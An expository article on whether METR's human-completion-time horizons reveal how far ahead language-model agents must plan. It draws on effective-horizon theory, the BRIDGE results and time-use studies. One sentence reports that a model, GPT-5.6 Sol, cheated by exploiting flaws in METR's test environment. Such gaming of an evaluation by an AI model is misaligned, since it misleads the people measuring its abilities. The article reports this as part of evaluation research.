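# Decision Depth and Human Completion Time in Language-Model Agent Tasks

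## What human completion time measures and what decision depth means

In AI evaluation, an agent is a language model that uses tools such as a command line, turn after turn, until it submits a result or uses up its budget. Evaluators often rate agents by human completion time, which is how long a skilled person takes to finish the tasks that the agent can finish. The best-known rating of this kind is the time horizon, published by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. An agent's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks on which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

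Decision depth, unlike completion time, is the number of steps ahead an agent must compare consequences to choose a good next action, given a stated way of valuing what comes after. A long task can have a small decision depth, because a day's work may consist of several hundred small choices, each easy to make well on its own. People still readily infer a large decision depth from a long completion time, because a job that fills an engineer's day sounds like it needs a day's worth of planning ahead. The difference matters for the claim that training on long tasks favours models that search internally, comparing alternatives within their activations. That claim is much weaker if long tasks seldom reward such comparison.

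### How METR turns human hours into a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks from three suites. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with human completion times from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as writing a fast GPU kernel. The remaining 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. One is to pick which of four files most likely contains a password. The researchers wrote the SWAA tasks because early models such as GPT-2 could not complete anything longer.

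Skilled professionals then made timed attempts at most of the tasks, with bonuses for finishing and for finishing quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. Successful attempts of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours, while the ordinary average would be two hours and twenty minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts agents' success better. One of the paper's main authors estimated in a later note for METR that switching to the ordinary average has an effect of about 25%.

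The calculation excludes failed attempts. Many people failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early, but excluding failures still makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. On the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data and found that counting the failures raises agents' horizons by 28 to 47% but barely changes how fast the horizons double.

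RE-Bench, by contrast, gave its human participants a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could. Kwa and colleagues therefore rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours and counted an agent as successful if it matched the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours. The rating reflects the time limit the designers set, not a measurement of how long the work takes.

With a length for every task and a record of each agent's successes and failures, METR fits a curve for each agent:

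$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here p is the probability that the agent completes the task, t is the task's human completion time, and h and β are fitted. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is σ(0), or 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the average slope on these three suites is roughly 0.6. With logarithms to base 2, that multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 each time task length doubles. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then complete about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

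The formula resembles those that psychologists use to score exams, but an exam model estimates each question's difficulty from people's answers, while METR sets a task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of its human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs by allowing the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to be nonlinear. Difficulty for AIs was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes of human time and close to linear elsewhere, so the jump from three minutes to 30 is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours. If human time is an uneven measure even of difficulty, it deserves still less trust as a measure of depth.

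Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can also differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Completion time also depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave issues from one of their own code repositories to outside contractors, the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions earned full marks. The problem was no deeper for the contractor, so much of the extra time must reflect missing context. What we can learn about planning from completion time therefore depends on how people spend that time.

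In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. On this suite GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR corrected an error in its fitting method that March. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. On 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Finding the length at which an agent fails half the time requires many tasks of about that length, including a good number that the agent fails. The 1.1 suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the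 suite as nearly saturated. METR (2026) also found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These add far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that called for judgment than on work that called for coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues from usage data inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work are much shorter than extrapolations from the benchmark suggest.

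The idea of rating AI by human completion time is older than these measurements. Kwa and colleagues credit it to Richard Ngo, who proposed in 2023 to grade general AI by the length of time over which a system outperforms most human experts at most tasks. His "one-month AGI" beats most knowledgeable people who are given a month of working hours. Kwa and colleagues also point to the 2020 "bio-anchors" framework of Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, which includes a quantity named "effective horizon length". Cotra's quantity is used to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with transformative effects, not to compare a finished agent with human working time. The "effective horizon" of Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan is a different quantity, a formal measure of how much lookahead and sampling a task requires.

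### States, actions, policies and lookahead

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, describe a task as a decision process. At each step, the task is in some state s. For a coding agent, the state includes the contents of the files, the running programs and whatever the agent has seen so far. The agent takes an action a, such as editing a line or running the tests, and the task moves to a new state. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. The nominal horizon, T, is the number of actions in the whole task. The agent receives a reward at some point, often only at the end, such as 1 if the program works and 0 if it does not.

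The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the expected final outcome of taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. A locally greedy agent compares only single actions and takes the one with the highest estimated Q-value. An agent with a lookahead of k steps compares sequences of k actions, values the state at the end of each by the expected outcome of following π from there, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With ten options at each step, the number of sequences grows tenfold with each added step of lookahead, reaching a million at six steps.

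Decision depth at a given state is the smallest k at which this procedure picks a good action. It depends heavily on the policy that supplies the values. An agent that knew the exact Q-values of the best possible policy could play perfect chess with k = 1, because those values would already account for all later moves. An agent that valued each state of a software project by what random keystrokes would achieve from there would rate almost every state as equally worthless, since random keystrokes do not produce working programs. It would have to look ahead nearly to the end of the project before one option appeared better than another. A task's decision depth is therefore defined only relative to a base policy, the default behaviour that plays out the rest of the task. For current agents, a trained language model is the natural candidate.

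### Four quantities and three one-day jobs

The term "long-horizon" can refer to human completion time, the number of actions an agent takes, the delay before a reward arrives, or decision depth. Three invented jobs, each of which takes a skilled person one eight-hour day, illustrate the differences.

| Job | Agent actions | Delay until reward | Decision depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel 500 files, with a checker that confirms each label | 500, or about ten with a script | Seconds | One step |
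| Fix a chain of 20 visible test failures | 100 to 200 | Minutes for each fix | One or two steps |
| Choose a data format, then build everything on it | 100 to 200 | Hours, for the choice of format | Dozens of steps at the choice, few afterwards |

Relabelling takes about a minute per file, and no label affects any other. METR would not count a day of this work as a one-day task, because it requires a task to be a coherent unit that nobody can trivially split up. It would likewise count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This rule excludes the simplest kind of job that is long without being deep.

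Test failures have to be fixed in order when each repair lets the program run a little further and exposes the next fault, so twenty engineers could not divide the work among themselves. METR describes a typical multi-hour task similarly, as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. But at every point an error message shows where to look, and the next test run shows whether the repair worked. Nobody needs to foresee the twentieth fault while repairing the first, so the decision depth stays small as long as early repairs do not spoil later ones.

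In the third job, an engineer decides in the first half hour how to store a set of records and spends the rest of the day writing code that reads and writes them. Two formats seem equally convenient until the last hour, when the program must look up records by date and one format makes this far too slow. An agent that can't judge data formats would have to trace both options through the rest of the day's work to see the difference. An engineer who has built ten such systems picks the right one immediately. The eight-hour job is the same for both, and they differ only in how well they value the options. After this choice, the remaining steps are about as shallow as fixing tests.

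Delay and depth are easy to confuse because both concern consequences that arrive late. If the checker in the relabelling job reported only at the end of the day, the delay would grow from seconds to eight hours, but the depth would remain one because the right label for a file would still be clear from the file itself. A long delay makes it hard to learn which actions led to the reward, while depth makes it hard to choose an action. Human completion time also doesn't determine the number of actions an agent takes. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions and often write in one go what a person writes by trial and error.

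### Two readings of a long task

Agents may fail at long tasks because these tasks have many shallow steps, each of which is another chance to make a mistake. METR raises the possibility that, where human time predicts difficulty well, the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of success at each step, with more steps in longer tasks. If any mistake fails the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 69 steps about half the time. At 99.5% reliability, it completes 138 steps about half the time. Its time horizon would double even though it looked no further ahead.

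The rival reading is that search grows with task length. Longer tasks would contain more choices like the data format, with consequences that appear later, so an agent good at eight-hour tasks would have to compare longer sequences of choices than an agent good at one-hour tasks. The agent might compare them in written reasoning, in a program that surrounds the model, or inside the network.

METR's curve fits either reading, because both predict that success falls as human time rises and the formula has no term for the cause. Slopes from other fields suggest that the cause varies. METR found a strong relation between length and difficulty in competitive programming, where it suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length. For questions about videos, the length of the video made little difference, probably because a longer video does not mean more steps to the answer.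 A single task can also fit both readings, as the data-format job does, because it has one deep choice and a day of shallow ones. Separating the readings requires evidence about individual steps: what people do during the measured time, which choices change the final result, and whether agents do better when they look further ahead.

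## The theory of effective horizon

If a task offers A actions at each of T steps, there are A^T possible action sequences, and in the worst case only one of them earns a reward. A learner that knows nothing about the task then needs about A^T/2 trials for an even chance of success, because each unrewarded trial rules out only one sequence. With ten actions at each of 100 steps, that comes to 5 × 10^99 trials.

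Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms nevertheless master many video games within a few million steps, even though they explore largely at random. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) explains this with a measure called the effective horizon, H. H replaces T in the exponent, and it is much smaller than T in most of the games studied.

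### Greedy Over Random Policy

The definition rests on a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which builds a solution one action at a time. It has two settings: k is the number of steps it searches exhaustively, and m is the number of rollouts it spends on each sequence. To choose the action for step i, GORP works as follows:

1. List every sequence of k actions, of which there are A^k.
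2. For each sequence, run the task m times from the start. Each run repeats the actions GORP has already fixed for steps 1 to i − 1, takes the k actions of the sequence, and then acts at random until the task ends.
3. Average the reward that these m runs collect from step i onwards. This estimates the sequence's Q-value under the random policy.
4. Find the sequence with the highest average and keep only its first action, which becomes the choice for step i.
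5. Move on to step i + 1 and search again.

After T rounds, GORP returns a list of T actions. It performs k-step lookahead with a random base policy, except that it estimates the values by sampling instead of using exact values.

Each round takes A^k × m runs of T steps, and there are T rounds, so the total cost is T²A^k m steps. Because m equals A raised to the power log_A m, the cost can also be written as T² times A^(k + log_A m). Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon as the smallest value this exponent can take:

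$$H_k = k + \log_A m_k, \qquad H = \min_k H_k$$

Here m_k is the smallest number of rollouts with which GORP, using that k, finds an optimal policy with probability at least one half. If no number of rollouts is enough, H_k is infinite. With the best choice of k and m, GORP needs T²A^H steps.

In this formula, k is the term closest to decision depth. The other term, log_A m, reflects how many samples it takes to tell which option is better. Either term can make H large, so a large H does not by itself show that a task requires looking far ahead.

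### Three combination locks

Take a lock with three digits, so that A = 10 and T = 3, which opens for one combination and gives no other feedback. With k = 1, GORP tries each first digit and fills in the other two at random. Only runs that start with the right digit can open the lock, and only one in 100 of those does. Larger values of k leave less to chance. If a tie counts as a failure, the numbers are:

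| k | Rollouts per sequence, m_k | Runs per decision, 10^k × m_k | H_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 700 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 7 | 700 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,000 | 3 |

H is 2.85, barely below T. GORP takes 9 × 700 = 6,300 steps, more than the 1,500 needed to try half of all the combinations, because it starts a new search for every digit. Yet one step of lookahead is enough, because the right first digit has a small positive value under random play and every other digit has a value of zero. The lock is hard only because detecting this difference takes many samples.

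Now suppose the lock jams at the first wrong digit and gives one point for each correct digit before that. A single rollout per digit is enough, since the right digit adds at least one point and a wrong one adds none. H falls to 1 and the search to 90 steps. With 30 digits, H would still be 1, and GORP would need 9,000 steps to find one combination among 10^30. These numbers stay the same if the lock reveals the score only at the end, because every rollout runs to the end. Laidlaw and colleagues use a task of this kind to show that delayed rewards do not by themselves lengthen the effective horizon.

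Lookahead becomes necessary when a worse action offers a tempting immediate reward. Suppose the original lock gives a reward of 1 for opening, but one of the wrong first digits gives 0.75 immediately and jams the lock. GORP values the right first digit at only 0.01 when k = 1, because random play chooses the other two digits, and at 0.1 when k = 2, because random play still chooses the last. Both values are below 0.75, so GORP chooses the smaller reward however many rollouts it runs. Only at k = 3 does it value the right digit at 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that there are tasks of any length T that require k = T, and *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that the worst-case loss from k-step lookahead grows in proportion to T/(k + 1).

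In less extreme tasks, the number of rollouts needed depends on the gap in value between the best action and the next best. In the general bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove, this number grows with the inverse square of the gap. All else equal, distinguishing an action worth 0.52 from one worth 0.50 therefore takes 25 times as many rollouts as distinguishing one worth 0.60 from one worth 0.50.

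### What BRIDGE found in 155 games and puzzles

To find out which of these patterns is common, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a set of 155 environments in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. It contains 67 tasks from Atari video games, 55 computer-generated levels from the Procgen games, and 33 MiniGrid puzzles, in which an agent moves through small rooms to reach a goal. They used a program to enumerate every state of each task, tens of millions in the largest, so that they could calculate Q-values exactly. To keep this feasible, they shortened the tasks to between 10 and 200 steps. In most of the Atari games, one action lasts half a second of play.

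In about two thirds of the environments, it is optimal simply to take the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy. In other words, k = 1 is enough, even though the base policy presses buttons at random. The researchers compared this property with the success of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they allowed five million steps:

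| Is it optimal to be greedy on the random policy's Q-values? | PPO finds an optimal policy | PPO does not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments with the property and 29% of those without it. The full measure H, which also counts rollouts, predicts both whether PPO succeeds and how many steps it needs. Among the environments PPO solved, the number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the bound from H and 0.24 with the worst-case bound based on A and T alone. For DQN (deep Q-network), an older algorithm, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.15.

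BRIDGE includes several games at more than one length, which allows a direct look at whether longer tasks are deeper. Each cell below gives the smallest sufficient k, assuming exact Q-values, followed by an upper bound on H:

| Game | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 1; 7.4 | 1; 8.1 | 39; 55.4 | 3; 30.3 |
| Breakout | 1; 5.4 | 3; 17.3 | 74; 87.0 | 105; 114.9 |
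| Pong | 1; 3.2 | 13; 19.6 | 42; 70.1 | not included |

In Breakout and Pong, lookahead grows steeply with length. In Freeway, it stays at one step for lengths up to 70 steps, jumps at 100 and falls again at 200. Length is therefore not a reliable guide to depth, and these results don't support the view that long tasks are always shallow.

Two features of the calculation probably inflate the large values. It requires the best possible score, so a single missed point counts as failure. It also uses a random base policy, which soon loses the ball in Breakout and so gives little information about what good play could achieve later. The researchers also ran GORP with k = 1 on seven Atari games at full length, up to 27,000 steps (30 minutes of play), and compared scores instead of requiring perfection. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two of the games and one of them in three more. Good play in a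 very long game may therefore need far less lookahead than perfect play in a short one.

### The extension to environments with chance

A fixed list of actions is little use when chance affects the outcome. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made all 155 BRIDGE environments stochastic by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. For their analysis of k, they also lowered the standard of success from the best possible return to 95% of it. Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values still met that standard in more than half of the environments, and two to five steps of lookahead met it in many others.

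Their stochastic effective horizon no longer refers to GORP. It is the minimum over k of

$$\bar H_k = k + \log_A \frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}$$

where Δ_k is the smallest gap, in any state, between the value of the best action and that of the next best after k − 1 steps of looking ahead. The researchers also replaced GORP with an algorithm called SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning). GORP averages many runs from one state, which is impossible if the same state may never come up twice. SQIRL instead trains a neural network on random play to predict the value of an action in any state, and then extends the prediction back over a few steps.

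PPO found an optimal policy in 96 of the 155 stochastic environments, DQN in 76, SQIRL in 69 and GORP in 26. SQIRL, which never looked more than five steps ahead, solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. Shallow lookahead was therefore enough for most of the environments that both standard algorithms solved. But SQIRL failed in some environments that PPO solved, so shallow lookahead doesn't explain all of PPO's success.

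### Dependence on the base policy

The definition doesn't require the base policy to be random. Suppose a policy has learned to pick the right digit of the three-digit lock half the time at each position. After the right first digit, it opens the lock in one run out of four instead of one in 100. GORP with k = 1 then needs three rollouts per digit, or 30 runs per decision instead of 700, so H drops from 2.85 to 1.48 even though the lock is the same.

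Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on 82 BRIDGE environments by starting PPO from a trained policy. They trained the policy to imitate recordings of human players for the Atari games, and on 500 other levels for Procgen. They report that the change in H accurately predicted how the trained policy affected the number of steps PPO needed. Three of the four older measures they compared do not depend on the starting policy, and the fourth gave very inaccurate predictions.

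Reward shaping adds small rewards for progress without changing the best policy, like the points for correct digits in the second lock. The researchers made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid puzzles, with rewards for approaching the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. The change that H predicted correlated only moderately with the actual change in training steps, at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure that ignores everything beyond a fixed planning window did better for DQN, at 0.70.

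Training can also lengthen the effective horizon. If a policy has learned never to take an action that the task requires, its rollouts will never show that action's value, and only exhaustive lookahead can find it. Laidlaw and colleagues guarded against this by penalising trained policies for giving any action too little probability. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) reaches a related theoretical conclusion about language models, that how efficiently a model can explore depends on its coverage, meaning how much probability the pretrained model gives to near-optimal responses.

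A language-model agent's effective horizon therefore depends on both the model and the task. For the same bug, one model may need hundreds of trial continuations to identify the right first edit, while another may need only one. Much of the literature on agents defines long tasks differently. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, defines "long-horizon" by the number of steps a task requires, regardless of the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number a run actually takes, since repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. In its main example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two changes outside its own workspace, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. These distinctions help explain why some runs are long, but neither work's definition measures how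 far ahead the agent had to look.

### Pass/fail tasks and language models

Most agent benchmarks score a task as passed or failed, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove a striking result about deterministic tasks of this kind. As long as the base policy gives every action some probability, k = 1 is always enough. An action has a positive Q-value exactly when success is still possible after it, so a learner that always picks the highest value never closes off its last route to success. All the difficulty lies in the number of rollouts. If the base policy succeeds with a probability of at least p after every action from which success is still possible, then

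$$H \le 1 + \log_A \frac{\ln(2T)}{p}$$

The bound holds because the chance that m rollouts from a viable action all fail is at most (1 − p)^m, which is no more than e^(−pm). With m = ln(2T)/p rollouts, that chance is at most 1/(2T) per step, so the chance of going wrong anywhere in T steps is at most one half.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, come closest to applying these ideas to language models. They treat a mathematical solution as a sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time, rewarded only if the answer is correct. They prove that acting greedily on the Q-values of a uniformly random policy is optimal in this setting. They describe earlier evidence for the idea as mostly empirical, but the pass/fail theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues already covers this case.

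The theorem alone is of little practical help because random tokens almost never form a correct solution. ROVER, the training method developed by He and colleagues, therefore represents the Q-values through the language model's own parameters, which start from its pretrained knowledge. It also samples from the promising tokens instead of always taking the best one, to keep solutions varied. On three sets of competition problems, it raised the share solved at the first attempt by 8.2 percentage points over existing methods. This result is evidence for a simple training method on mathematics, but it does not give a value for H.

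No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have calculated the effective horizon of a language-model agent on software or research tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) uses the phrase, but in discussing how long the example runs used in training should be.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, isolated the effect of length by building tasks with identical decision rules that differed only in the number of actions required. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable, partly because the model seldom found a successful sequence and partly because it was hard to tell which actions deserved credit. Training with shorter horizons was more stable, and the resulting models also performed better on longer versions of the tasks.

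The pass/fail bound shows how this can happen without any increase in depth. The agent that is 99% reliable at each step and fails after any mistake succeeds about half the time on a 69-step task, where the bound is about ten rollouts per action. On a 690-step task, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and the bound is about 7,400. H has risen considerably, though k is still 1. A measured rise in H with task length would therefore not show whether long tasks require more planning or only give the agent more chances to make a mistake.

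### What does not carry over to agents

GORP tries every available action, which is feasible with the 3 to 18 actions of a BRIDGE game. A coding agent can type any command or write any file, so nobody can list all its options. If each token counts as an action, even k = 1 requires testing the whole vocabulary at every step. A practical version would let the model propose a few candidates and compare those, but it would not test good actions that the model failed to propose. H also depends on what counts as an action, because it is a logarithm to base A. A decision that takes 700 runs has an effective horizon of 2.85 with ten actions and 1.42 with 100, so the number of runs per decision is a safer basis for comparison than H.

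Partial observation causes a different problem. In a deterministic task, GORP needs only a fixed list of actions, so it could repair a program without ever reading an error message, by starting over until it found edits that worked. A real agent sees only part of the state and spends many of its actions finding out more, such as by opening files or running tests. The value of such an action depends on what the agent does with the information. Opening a log file is worthless under a random base policy, which ignores what the file contains, but it may be the best action available under a capable model. H would also have to account for situations that look the same to the agent but require different actions, which the original definition leaves out.

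The measure also does not account for generalisation, which means using what was learned in one state to act well in another. In the 30-step version of Pong, the bound from H predicts that learning takes about five billion steps. GORP needed over 80 million, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO and DQN learned once how to hit the ball and reused the skill, while GORP had to work out every step separately. Such reuse is likely to matter even more for a language model that has read millions of programs.

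Finally, optimality is a weak standard for actions in a pass/fail task. An edit is optimal if the best possible programmer could still pass the task after it, so an edit that leaves the agent a 1% chance of passing can be as optimal as one that leaves it a 90% chance. The theorem that k = 1 is enough therefore does not show that agents can do without foresight, because real agents have to finish the work with their own fallible policies, usually without thousands of rollouts to guide them. For these agents, the relevant measure is how much each option changes their own chance of passing, which researchers can estimate by restarting real runs from intermediate points.

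## How skilled people spend the hours

METR times people on tasks in the same computing environment that the agents use, and records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of these recordings. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25 and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. People also spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding (passing network traffic from one port to another), even though METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge.

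Neither activity involves comparing future steps. On a ten-minute task, instructions and submission alone would leave between two and a half and seven and a half minutes for everything else. The time they take is roughly fixed, so it should matter much less on long tasks. Ten minutes of reading is only 2% of an eight-hour day. Recall may take more time on a longer task, which can keep raising things that a person has to look up again.

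METR tried to exclude such overhead when timing its one-step SWAA tasks. Its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, too much for a step that takes under two seconds, so METR started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when the person chose a response. METR's scale of task lengths therefore combines times that mostly exclude this overhead with times that include it.

The 50 recordings are a small sample, and Kwa and colleagues give no separate breakdown for tasks of several hours. There are few recordings of the longest tasks because METR estimated most of their lengths instead of timing people. We therefore know most about how people spend their time on shorter tasks, where deep planning is least likely.

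### The same repairs by contractors and maintainers

Comparing people who know a program with people who don't gives a rough idea of how much time missing context adds. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from METR's code for analysing its own results, and split one into two because it described two unrelated jobs. The code's maintainers had resolved the issues in their normal work. Outside contractors and three AI models then attempted some of the same issues. Maintainers marked the results as they would a colleague's proposed change: 1 if they could accept it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

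| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 min | none | – | – | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | none | – | – | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 | 0 |

The contractor on issue 9-2 worked on a slightly different version. The contractor on issue 8 spent 113 minutes without producing an acceptable change, so the true ratio for that issue is probably higher.

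The ratios vary by a factor of more than three, but the differences are much more similar. Contractors needed 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes more than the maintainers. With only four cases this may be a coincidence, but the contractors seem to have spent a fixed hour and a quarter or so getting to know the code, rather than being slower by a constant factor on every job. Their questions suggest the same. They asked "what is DVC?" (a tool for managing data and the steps that process it) and "what is bootstrapping again?" (a statistical method for estimating uncertainty).

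A second check by Kwa and colleagues fits this pattern. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real issues from open-source projects, each with an estimate of how long an engineer would need to fix it after spending a few hours getting to know the code. METR had its own contractors do six of them. Four issues estimated at less than 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean was 33 minutes, compared with the roughly four minutes METR would have assigned from the estimates. Two issues estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, well within their estimated range. Unfamiliarity with the code thus made some of the short jobs take much longer but had no visible effect on the long ones.

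Most of the contractor's extra time probably reflects missing context, but some may have gone into tracing what a change would affect. A maintainer already knows this, so the contractor may have had to look further ahead to evaluate the same options. That extra depth would come from the contractor's lack of knowledge rather than from the issue itself. The comparison covers only jobs that experts find short, because the one issue that took a maintainer nearly four hours has no contractor time.

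Issue 11 needed hardly any planning but was still hard for models. It required simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer did this in five minutes, while the models failed in all of about 30 runs. On two other issues that took a maintainer five minutes, o1 averaged more than 0.8. Contractors took 69 to 93 minutes on each of the three issues, so neither the maintainer's time nor the contractors' time predicts which one the models would fail. Kwa and colleagues thought that the models were good with the tools and techniques but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase.

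Overall, the models' success rates matched contractors' times better than maintainers'. This is a reason to rate tasks by how long they take people without much context, as METR does, but such ratings include the time those people spend acquiring context. The ratings also depend on skill. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than the professionals whose times it used.

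### Scrambling the file names

Kwa and colleagues also altered a task to see how the change affected human completion time and an agent's success. In the original version, a person or agent had to search nested folders of research documents for a fact, such as how many tasks the best agent completed "according to the AR report". In the altered version, the folders had random numbers for names and the files had names like "final" or "my_file". The question referred to one of the resources in a given folder instead of the AR report.

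| Version | Human time | o1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 24 minutes | 34% |
| Scrambled names | 53 minutes | 50% |

Meaningless names more than doubled human time because people had to open more files before finding the right one. The change added nothing to plan for, since opening a wrong file loses only the time spent reading it. The decision depth is therefore about the same in both versions.

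Based on the average slope of METR's curve, an increase in human completion time from 24 to 53 minutes should reduce a success rate of 34% to about 21%. The rate instead rose to 50%, apparently because the original wording had misled the agent. It often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more generally and found the document more often.

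Since the researchers changed the question along with the names, the result doesn't show that scrambled names help a model. The sample was also small, about 100 runs across the two versions. If they were evenly divided, chance alone would produce a gap of at least ten percentage points about three times in ten. But the human result still shows that time can double without any apparent increase in depth, and the agent's result shows that extra human time need not make a task harder for a model.

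### The eight hours of RE-Bench

RE-Bench's eight hours are a time limit set by its designers, while on most HCAST tasks the clock stops when the person reaches a target score. A fixed limit is a reasonable way to compare scores, because most of the seven problems have no natural end. In one, participants write a program that computes a running sum on a graphics processor as fast as possible. In another, they shorten the running time of a script that trains a language model. They could always try to save a little more time. If the designers had allowed four hours, METR would presumably have rated the same problems as four-hour tasks and set a lower standard for success. The designers intended each problem to occupy an expert for about eight hours, so the figure isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't measure how much time any part of the work needs.

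Human completion time is a poor measure of decision depth. One engineer might spend an eight-hour day making 50 small changes, measuring the speed after each and keeping those that help. Another might spend the morning working out a new design that becomes faster only when it is complete. Both could reach the same score in the same time, although the first never had to plan beyond the next measurement. An agent passes if it matches the average human score, whichever approach it uses. OpenAI's o3 did this in 40% of its runs and o1 in 7%, but we can't tell from these rates alone whether o3 planned further ahead or only tried more things.

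Participants in RE-Bench could use AI tools, so Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores may be higher than unaided people would have achieved.

### Programmers in the field

METR's tasks are self-contained exercises, so time spent on them could differ from time spent on ordinary work. Software engineering researchers have studied ordinary work for decades. Much of this research concerns program comprehension, which includes reading code and documentation and inspecting a running program to find out what it does.

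Professional developers spent about 58% of their time on comprehension, according to an analysis of logs that covered web browsers and document editors as well as the programming environment. The analysis used the same four categories as Minelli, Mocci and Lanza's *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, which sorts activity into navigation, editing, comprehension and everything else. Minelli, Mocci and Lanza objected that claims such as the common one that comprehension takes up half of a developer's time often rest on anecdotes. They instead analysed interaction data, a log of what developers do inside their programming environment, such as opening a file or editing a line.

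Siegmund wrote in *Program Comprehension* (2016) that the time developers need to understand code had remained high for thirty years, despite much research on tools to reduce it. Programming changed greatly over those years. In a 2025 retrospective on a 2004 paper, Ko, Myers and colleagues describe how developers in the early 2000s moved from the command line to integrated environments and from offline to online work. Understanding existing code therefore seems to be a lasting part of the job rather than a defect of one generation of tools.

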